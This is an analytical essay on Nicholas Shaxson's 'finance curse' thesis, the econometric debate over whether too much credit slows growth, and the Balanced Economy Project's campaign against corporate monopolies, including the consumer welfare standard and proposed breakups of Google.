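Oil and finance both draw people from other work with high wages, raise local prices, and go through booms and busts. Both also offer easy money to whoever controls access to it. Shaxson compares writing a new secrecy law to striking oil.

But oil is in the ground whatever a government does, whereas people and policies create a financial centre, and different policies could shrink it. Every economy also needs some banking. Christensen and colleagues list several more differences. Financial firms can move abroad, but oilfields can't. Oil busts usually start abroad, while financial crises often start at home. Oil money comes out of the ground, but much of the money at the top of finance comes from poorer people in the same country. Financial centres also avoid war, because investors want stability. Political capture is a by-product of the money in an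 oil state, but a financial centre needs it to reassure investors that the rules won't change.

The difference in scale may matter most. Minerals made up almost all of Angola's exports. TheCityUK, a lobby group with no reason to understate the figures, put finance and related professional services at 12.6 per cent of Britain's output and financial services at 12 per cent of its tax revenue. A British government therefore still has to raise most of its money from the rest of the economy. In *Poisoned Wells*, much of the damage came from rulers who didn't need their citizens' taxes. That hardly applies to Britain, though it may fit a small tax haven better.

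### How much credit is too much?

Economists had long found that countries with more developed financial systems grew faster. After the crisis, Jean-Louis Arcand, Enrico Berkes and Ugo Panizza, in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Too Much Finance?* (2012), and Cecchetti and Kharroubi, in a BIS paper of the same year, tested whether this relationship eventually reverses. Both teams compared countries' growth with the amount of credit to the private sector, meaning loans to households and companies, as a share of GDP. They allowed the relationship to bend by including the square of credit. Leaving out other influences, the equation is:

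growth = β₁C + β₂C²

Here C is credit divided by GDP, and growth is the yearly percentage growth of GDP per person. Both teams found a positive β₁ and a negative β₂, so growth rises with credit at first and then falls. The peak is at C = −β₁/(2β₂). Baker and colleagues give Arcand's coefficients as 5.3 and −2.6, which puts the peak at 102 per cent of GDP. Cecchetti and Kharroubi's coefficients, 3.6 and −1.8, put it at 100 per cent. The threshold is uncertain even within one study, since Christensen and colleagues quote Arcand's team as finding a peak at 76 per cent, with harm beginning at 90 per cent and becoming statistically significant above 113 per cent.

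Britain averaged 160 per cent between 1995 and 2015, well above all these thresholds. Arcand's team still found the bend after accounting for banking crises, economic volatility and the quality of institutions.

However, private credit is an odd measure of the City of London. It includes every British mortgage but misses much of London's international business, such as trading currencies for foreign clients. The studies may show only that a country can borrow too much, not that it can have too many foreign banks. Christensen and colleagues leave open whether the harm comes from credit, short-term capital or finance's international business.

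### Doctors and telephones

The economist Cline (2015) made the main challenge to these studies in *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion?*, published by the Peterson Institute in Washington. He replaced credit with the number of doctors per person and found that too many doctors also seemed to slow growth. In a follow-up, *Further Statistical Debate On 'Too Much Finance'*, he reports the same result for telephones and research workers.

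Rich countries have more telephones, doctors and bank credit than poor ones, and they tend to grow more slowly because they have less catching up to do. If an equation gives credit a positive effect on growth at low levels, the curve has to bend downward at high levels to fit the slow growth of rich countries. Cline showed algebraically that anything that rises with income will tend to produce this bend, even if it does no harm, as is presumably the case with telephones. Shaxson and Christensen had raised a similar problem two years earlier, when they argued that finance doesn't necessarily make countries rich just because rich countries have a lot of it.

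Cline accepted that finance can become excessive, and gave Iceland and Ireland as examples. His objection was to treating the thresholds as established.

Panizza, Arcand and Berkes (2015), in *Too much finance or statistical illusion*, replied that their result was robust but agreed that economists needed to do more work on what causes the bend. Their earlier checks for crises and institutions don't resolve Cline's objection, because none of them removes the link between credit and income. A later study by Cecchetti and Kharroubi provides a better answer. They found that during financial booms productivity growth fell most in manufacturing industries that depended on research or outside finance. A general slowdown in rich countries wouldn't explain why some industries slowed more than others.

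### The £4.5 trillion estimate

Baker and colleagues applied the two 2012 studies to Britain and estimated that too much finance had cost the country £4.5 trillion between 1995 and 2015. That is about two and a half years of output, or £67,500 per person.

| Cost | Estimate | What they assumed would otherwise have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misallocated people and money | £2.7 trillion | Credit stays at the level that maximises growth |
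| The 2008 crisis | £1.8 trillion | The economy keeps growing by 2.8 per cent a year after 2007 |
| Excess pay and profits (not in the total) | £680 billion | Finance workers earn what similar people earn elsewhere, and profits are a quarter lower |

They left out the last item because it moves money between people without shrinking the economy, and because foreigners may have paid much of it.

The first figure follows from Cecchetti and Kharroubi's equation, in which credit at 100 per cent of GDP adds 1.80 percentage points to growth and credit at 160 per cent adds 1.15. The difference of 0.65 points a year would have made the economy about 14 per cent larger after twenty years, as Baker and colleagues say. A loss that grows steadily from nothing to 14 per cent averages 7 per cent, so over twenty years it adds up to about 1.4 years of output. This part of the estimate depends entirely on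 the curve, and may be very small if Cline is right.

The £1.8 trillion figure doesn't depend on the curve, but it assumes that Britain could have kept growing at its 1980–2007 average rate. Christensen and colleagues argue that finance's profits before the crisis came largely at the expense of later growth. If so, some of the earlier growth was part of the same boom and couldn't have continued without it. Baker and colleagues defend the figure by pointing out that growth averaged 2.6 per cent over the much longer period from 1950 to 2007. They also attribute the whole loss to finance, including the effects of the government's spending cuts, which one economist they cite put at £228.5 billion.

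Adding the two parts implies that Britain's economy could have been roughly 30 per cent larger in 2015, which is a lot to expect from a smaller financial sector. Baker and colleagues say they used cautious figures to avoid counting the same losses twice, and the size of the result surprised them. Misallocation came to 147 per cent of a year's GDP in Britain, compared with at most 22 per cent in an earlier American estimate by Epstein and Montecino. Yet the two countries had similar levels of credit in 2008, at 195 per cent of GDP in the United States and 211 per cent in Britain, according to World Bank figures that Christensen and colleagues cite, so some of the gap may come from changes that Baker and colleagues made to the method.

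The estimate was connected to the campaign, having grown out of a workshop that Baker organised with the Tax Justice Network in November 2017. When it came out, the Tax Justice Network called for a 3 per cent tax on financial transactions, a 25 per cent corporation tax and controls on harmful capital flows. Baker and colleagues described their figure as an initial approximation that needed further research, but campaigners have kept using it, as in Tax Research UK's *The finance curse* (2025).

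### A good polemic that sold less well

Reviewers of the 2018 book mostly agreed that it was a good polemic. Penguin quotes the Financial Times, which listed it among the year's best economics books, calling it "hard-hitting, well written and informative". In the Observer, Oliver Bullough, who has also written a book about offshore money, called it a radical and important manifesto. The reviewer in Prospect's *What's the point of the City?* (2018) found it compelling as campaigning but thought Shaxson relied too much on anecdotes, dismissed opposing views, and wrote a general history of finance since the 1970s instead of making the case country by country. The Washington Post's reviewer, in a piece reprinted in the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf*, complained that Shaxson had shown correlation without proving causation and would convince only readers who already agreed.

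The Economist, for which Shaxson had once written, was the most hostile. It noted that GDP per person had grown faster in Britain than the rich-country average since the City's deregulation in 1986. Christensen and colleagues say that Britain has had no long-term growth advantage over its peers. Neither comparison shows how Britain would have done with a smaller City. The magazine agreed with Shaxson that parts of finance are useless and that London is too welcoming to dirty money. It wanted stricter regulation, including higher capital requirements and less speculative property lending, rather than a smaller sector. These aims could overlap in practice, since less property lending would also reduce the credit that Arcand's team had measured.

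Shaxson says the book sold "acceptably" but never had the success of *Treasure Islands*. In 2023 he gave one reason: academics had disputed the research on too much finance, making it "more contested". This can't be the whole explanation, because Cline's criticism came out three years before the book and few general readers would have known of it. Timing probably also mattered. *Treasure Islands* appeared in 2011, when people were still angry about the financial crisis, and Shaxson credits that anger with much of the tax justice movement's success.

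He still thinks *The Finance Curse* has the stronger political message. *Treasure Islands* tells British and American readers about harm to people in other countries, while the later book argues that they are being harmed themselves, which he considers a better basis for action at home. But the second message is also harder to prove. Readers could believe that tax havens hurt Ghana without changing their view of Britain, but to accept the finance curse they had to believe that an industry providing about a tenth of the country's taxes was making them poorer.

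## The Balanced Economy Project and the campaign against monopolies

When *The Finance Curse* came out in 2018, Shaxson had been following a new campaign in the United States for two years, in which a few journalists and lawyers were trying to revive the country's old hostility to monopolies. They reminded him of the early Tax Justice Network, and he wondered why nobody in Europe was doing the same.

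In November 2019 the network published Shaxson's long article *If tax havens scare you, monopolies should too. And vice versa*, in which he called for a European "Tax Justice Network for monopolies". His first example was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The European regulator responsible for Amazon's handling of customers' recordings was in Luxembourg, a country whose economy he thought relied on lenient treatment of multinationals. Google's and Facebook's regulators were in Ireland. Companies seemed to be choosing their data regulators the way they had long chosen where to pay tax.

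### From an article to an organisation

Shaxson sent the article to Barry Lynn, a former trade journalist who ran the Open Markets Institute in the United States and had helped start the movement there with his book *Cornered*. In late 2020 Lynn passed it to Michelle Meagher, a competition lawyer in London who had worked in private practice, for a regulator and at the World Bank. She had lost faith in the mainstream approach to competition around 2013, and her book *Competition is Killing Us* (2020) set out an alternative. Shaxson remembers an impatient email in which she asked the same question he had been asking himself.

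The Balanced Economy Project started with a newsletter, *The Counterbalance*, in March 2021. The first issue lists Meagher, Shaxson and Christensen as founders. A 2023 Tax Justice Network statement by Bou Mansour mentions only Meagher and Shaxson, so Christensen probably played a smaller part.

The Joffe Charitable Trust, a British foundation, gave the project its first funding. By the time the newsletter appeared, the founders had interviewed more than 60 people on several continents and concluded that no such group existed outside the United States. Meagher worked unpaid in the first year, while the Tax Justice Network supported Shaxson part time. In 2022 he spent much of his time raising funds and recruiting staff, again with a grant from the network. He continued to work for the network one day a week until May 2023, when he moved entirely to the new project.

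### What Bork changed

Antitrust is the use of competition law against monopolies, cartels and harmful mergers. Europeans call it competition policy. Shaxson and Meagher use the wider term "anti-monopoly" for the use of antitrust, tax and other regulation against concentrated corporate power. They also use "monopoly" loosely, for any firm with a lot of market power, meaning it can set prices or terms without losing its customers, workers or suppliers to rivals.

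Since the late 1970s antitrust has mostly followed the consumer welfare standard, which judges firms mainly by their effect on consumers through prices, output and efficiency. The American legal scholar Robert Bork popularised this standard in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He was criticising a real fault in earlier antitrust. According to the law review article *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement*, his book drew on an earlier complaint that antitrust even condemned mergers simply because they cut costs. Bork thought larger firms were often more efficient and would pass some of their savings on to customers. He also thought that if a monopoly overcharged, its profits would attract competitors.

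The name "consumer welfare standard" is a little misleading, because Bork's models counted companies' profits as well as consumers' gains. If a merger saves a company $10 million a year and lets it charge its customers $6 million more for the same goods, the company gains $16 million and the customers lose $6 million. Bork's test would allow this merger, but a test based only on the effect on consumers would block it.

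Shaxson and Meagher object to both versions because they leave out too much. Facebook charges its users nothing, so a test based on prices is of little use in judging what the company does with their data. A supermarket can keep prices low by imposing harsh terms on its suppliers. Oxfam Germany found 40 unfair conditions and fees that large supermarkets had imposed, including one that made suppliers help pay for the supermarkets' mergers.

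The Balanced Economy Project wants regulators to consider power, resilience and democracy as well. An efficient supply chain may depend on a single factory, and the world's reliance on Taiwan for semiconductors is dangerous even if the chips are cheap. Large firms can also use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them. The project therefore wants trade unions, small businesses and other citizens to have a say in competition policy, which it considers inherently political. It doesn't want more competition everywhere, because firms can compete by polluting more or paying less tax.

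### How tax havens and monopolies help each other

The 2019 article connects the new campaign to Shaxson's earlier work. Large companies use tax havens more easily than small ones, and they can spend what they save on buying competitors. If a multinational paid a hypothetical 10 per cent tax on its profits and a local firm paid 25 per cent, each $100 of profit would leave the multinational $90 and the local firm $75. The multinational would then have a fifth more to spend, even if its products were no better. Shaxson cites research showing that big American businesses have had a tax advantage over smaller ones since the mid-1980s.

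Market power also makes it easier to avoid tax. A patent is a legal monopoly that a company can place in a tax haven, much as SABMiller placed its beer brands in the Netherlands. A very large company can also demand tax breaks, as Amazon did when American states competed to host its second headquarters. Shaxson therefore regards unitary taxation, which treats a multinational as one business, as a tool against monopolies too.

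He adds that profit shifting weakens workers, because the local subsidiary can report a loss and say it has no money for wages. In 2012 South African police fired on miners at Marikana who were demanding higher pay, killing or injuring nearly 100 people. A South African research centre later calculated that ending a profit-shifting arrangement with Bermuda could have funded an extra 3,500 to 4,000 rand a month for each rock drill operator.

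Shaxson says a firm with market power can pass a tax rise on to anyone except its shareholders, but this is doubtful. If a monopoly already charges the price that brings it the most profit, a 25 per cent tax on that profit gives it no reason to change the price, since the same price also maximises the 75 per cent it keeps. Real corporation taxes also fall on ordinary returns to investment, so firms may pass on some of the cost, whether or not they are monopolies.

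### The defence of the consumer standard

Supporters of the consumer welfare standard worry about regulators' mistakes. According to an article from the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, consumers lose both when the law allows harmful conduct and when it forbids conduct that would have lowered prices or raised output. Making one mistake less likely increases the risk of the other, and companies and courts also spend money working out what the law permits. If regulators also had to weigh democracy and resilience, their decisions would presumably become harder to predict.

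The law professor Thomas Lambert makes a related case in *Attachment to Submission from Thomas Lambert*, a paper sent to the House Judiciary Committee. He would apply antitrust law only when a firm extends its market power and harms consumers, no other law or private arrangement could fix the problem with less distortion, and officials wouldn't need extensive knowledge or much discretion. On this view, privacy law should deal with Facebook's use of data and labour law with low wages. Shaxson answers that powerful companies block or evade those laws, so governments have to reduce the companies' power first.

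Marina Lao took a middle position, proposing stronger enforcement within the consumer welfare approach. Her article appeared in Competition Policy International's *CPI Antitrust Chronicle* in November 2019, alongside Meagher's essay "Powerless Antitrust" and other articles about the standard. Much of Shaxson's evidence fits Lao's proposal. He complains about high American phone bills, Amazon's fees and rising prices in general, all of which a regulator could attack under the existing standard. His case for replacing the standard depends more on the examples where prices are low or zero.

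Other critics think the movement blames monopolies for too much. In Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith called Lynn "monomaniacally obsessed" with monopoly power. The first issue of *The Counterbalance* is open to the same criticism, since it links monopolies to inequality, poor regions, environmental damage, empty high streets, a weaker press and threats to national security. It says that workers' falling share of income has several causes, but describes the others as closely connected to monopoly power.

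### Is Europe doing better?

The economist Thomas Philippon argues that Europe, once known for weak antitrust, now keeps its markets more competitive than the United States does. Shaxson used Philippon's estimate that more competition would save American households $600 billion a year, but *The Counterbalance* said Philippon was wrong about Europe.

The main evidence against Philippon is the European Commission's record on mergers. Shaxson and Godfrey (2024), in *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm*, report that the Commission blocked 14 of 6,462 notified mergers between 2005 and 2023, or 0.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent between 1991 and 2004. The low rate doesn't prove much, because many mergers are harmless, companies may not propose the ones they expect to lose, and the Commission approves others only after the companies agree to sell parts of their business. If mergers that companies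 abandoned under pressure are counted in both periods, the later rate is 0.7 per cent, less than half the earlier one.

Philippon compares Europe with the United States, while Shaxson judges it by what he thinks regulators should be doing. The 2019 article acknowledges that the problem is generally worse in the United States. Not all of its figures for Europe are alarming. In air transport, for example, the ten largest companies have on average over 80 per cent of each national market, but ten companies of similar size could still compete hard.

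### The rise in markups

*The Counterbalance* says that markups worldwide have risen from 10 per cent above production costs in the 1980s to 60 per cent, and presents this as proof that the consumer welfare standard has failed even consumers. The 2019 article had given a rise of the same size, from about 20 to 70 per cent, citing a 2018 paper by the economists Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout.

Economists define a markup as price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Companies don't publish their marginal costs, so researchers estimate them, and the estimate depends on which expenses count as production costs. Suppose a product once cost a firm $100 to make and sold for $110. The firm now sells it for $160, still spends $100 making it, and spends another $50 on research and marketing. Its markup has risen from 10 to 60 per cent, but its profit is still $10. Measured markups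 could therefore rise in an economy with more software and brands without companies becoming more profitable.

Shaxson partly answers this in his article. The economist Simcha Barkai found that workers' pay and the cost of capital had both fallen as shares of American companies' income, while the share going to profit had risen by about $14,000 per worker by 2014. Barkai deducted the cost of capital, so ordinary investment can't explain the increase. Unmeasured spending on software or brands might still explain part of it, and the finding covers only the United States. The Regulatory Transparency Project, a programme of the conservative Federalist Society, disputes the movement's empirical claims more generally.

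In a 2025 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Shaxson, Blankertz, Davies and other colleagues wrote that calculations of marginal cost rest on assumptions nobody can verify. They were criticising the economists whom companies hire, but the same objection applies to the worldwide markup estimates, which also depend on marginal cost.

### When and how to break up a company

In July 2024 Shaxson and Claire Godfrey published *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* for the Balanced Economy Project. Regulators usually fine a dominant firm or order it to behave differently. The head of the Commission's competition department said that enforcers hate such orders and that the orders usually don't work. A firm that still profits from the forbidden conduct will look for ways around the order, so someone has to keep watching it. Shaxson and Godfrey argue that a breakup permanently removes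 the firm's motive.

Their best example is Google's advertising business. Google runs the main tools that websites use to sell advertising space, the tools advertisers use to buy it, and the exchange that matches the two. A Google executive compared this to a bank owning the New York Stock Exchange. If separate companies owned these parts, the exchange would have no reason to favour Google's other services.

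Shaxson and Godfrey don't want to break up every large company. An aircraft maker needs to be big, and they think Boeing harmed itself by selling core divisions. A firm that grew by inventing useful things is a worse candidate for a breakup than one that bought its rivals. Railways are often natural monopolies, because building competing networks makes no sense, and Britain's attempt to split its railway went badly. Regulators should also check that market power caused the problem, since a breakup isn't the remedy for something like a car company fitting faulty parts.

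The simplest way to break up a company is to reverse a merger. In 2021, Britain ordered Facebook to sell Giphy, which it had recently bought. Regulators can also separate businesses with conflicting interests, such as Amazon's marketplace and Amazon's own shop, which competes with other sellers there. Weaker measures keep the businesses under one owner but require separate accounts or management.

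Shaxson and Godfrey use the breakup of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to show that a very large company can be divided. AT&T agreed to the breakup in 1982 and completed it in 1984, creating seven regional companies. It had to divide 70 million customer accounts, 24,000 buildings, 177,000 vehicles and a million employees. Competition increased and technology improved quickly, but regulators later let many of the pieces merge again. AT&T already had regional subsidiaries, which made it easier to decide where to divide it. Shaxson and Godfrey think undoing technology mergers may be easier still, since it mostly means rewriting computer code. That seems optimistic, because merged companies also share staff, data and customers.

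Shaxson and Godfrey say existing laws allow breakups. In the European Union, regulators can order one only if no change in the company's behaviour would be equally effective, or if such a change would burden the company more than a breakup. They contrast this with the United States, where they say proving monopolisation is enough. But American courts also require proof that a firm gained or kept its monopoly by improper means, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

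### Google after the report

Shaxson and Godfrey hoped that American and European cases against Google's advertising technology would lead to one of the most beneficial breakups in history. Shaxson was still optimistic shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. In *EU vs. US or People vs. Billionaires?* (2025), an article for The Nation, he pointed out that 18 former European presidents and prime ministers had just called for a breakup, and that some Republicans also disliked monopolies.

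The results in September 2025 fell short of this. In a separate American case about Google's search monopoly, the judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying other firms to make Google their default search engine. John Newman, a former deputy director at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in The Sling that the decision should at least have banned Google's existing payment deals, and predicted that Google would break the law again. Days later the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, but did not order a sale at that point. The fine was less than 2 per cent of the $250 billion or more that Shaxson thought Google earned from advertising in a year.

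*The Corner Newsletter* (2025), from Lynn's Open Markets Institute, compared the American and European actions that month and urged Americans to take inspiration from Europe. Six years earlier, Shaxson had wanted Europeans to copy the institute.

Even a full breakup of Google's advertising technology might achieve less than Shaxson expects. He and Godfrey call it the main source of Google's revenue, but most of that revenue comes from advertisements on Google's own search pages. Selling the exchange and the tools for other websites would not affect those advertisements.

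### Harvard, AI and a book on market power

Shaxson left the Balanced Economy Project in 2024 to write a book on market power. It is due out in 2026, according to ProMarket's author page, though no publisher seems to have listed it yet. The Carr-Ryan Center at Harvard Kennedy School named him a Technology and Human Rights Fellow for 2025–26. The programme's theme is "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy", and one of its directors is Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a 2019 book on surveillance capitalism. Shaxson had used the term in The Nation for advertising businesses that collect people's data and influence how they shop and vote.

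His published comments on AI are brief and mostly concern who controls it. In the 2024 report, he and Godfrey warn that large technology companies are "fast locking down" AI and will use it to strengthen this kind of advertising. They want to separate the ownership of data from its storage and from its analysis, including analysis by AI. They also criticise the Tony Blair Institute, which technology companies help fund, for saying that competition policy should be comfortable with AI businesses becoming giants. They leave out of the quotation that the institute meant businesses from across the UK, but give the full sentence in a footnote.

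His recent work with academics is more technical. In the ProMarket article on excessive prices, Blankertz and colleagues count only ten cases that the European Commission has decided since 2000. The Commission conclusively found an excessive price in just one, against Deutsche Post, which it fined €1,000. Blankertz and colleagues propose using company accounts to check whether a firm earns much more than its investors need. For example, if a company has €1 billion of capital and earns 25 per cent on it when investors would accept 10 per cent, its excess profit is €150 million a year. This method works even for Meta, Facebook's owner, which charges its users nothing.

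High profits may also reward a good product or a risky investment, so the calculation alone can't prove abuse. Davies and Padilla (2019) wrote *Excessive intervention?* for Compass Lexecon, one of the consultancies that Blankertz and colleagues criticise. They described a general view among economists that such cases often do more harm than good, especially where new competitors can enter and bring prices down. That objection is weaker for medicines, where entry can be slow or impossible. Blankertz and colleagues' strongest example is the drug company Aspen, which priced its cancer drugs almost 300 per cent above their costs on average. The Commission got Aspen to lower its prices.

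In another ProMarket article, Shaxson, Benjamin Wood and three others argue that weak enforcement and a narrow concern with prices and output have helped the makers of tobacco and ultra-processed food to increase demand for harmful products. This is a good challenge to the consumer welfare standard, under which cheaper and more plentiful cigarettes normally count as a gain. But it also complicates the case against monopolies. A cigarette monopoly would normally raise prices and sell less, which is better for health, unless it spent enough of its profits on marketing and lobbying to outweigh the effect.
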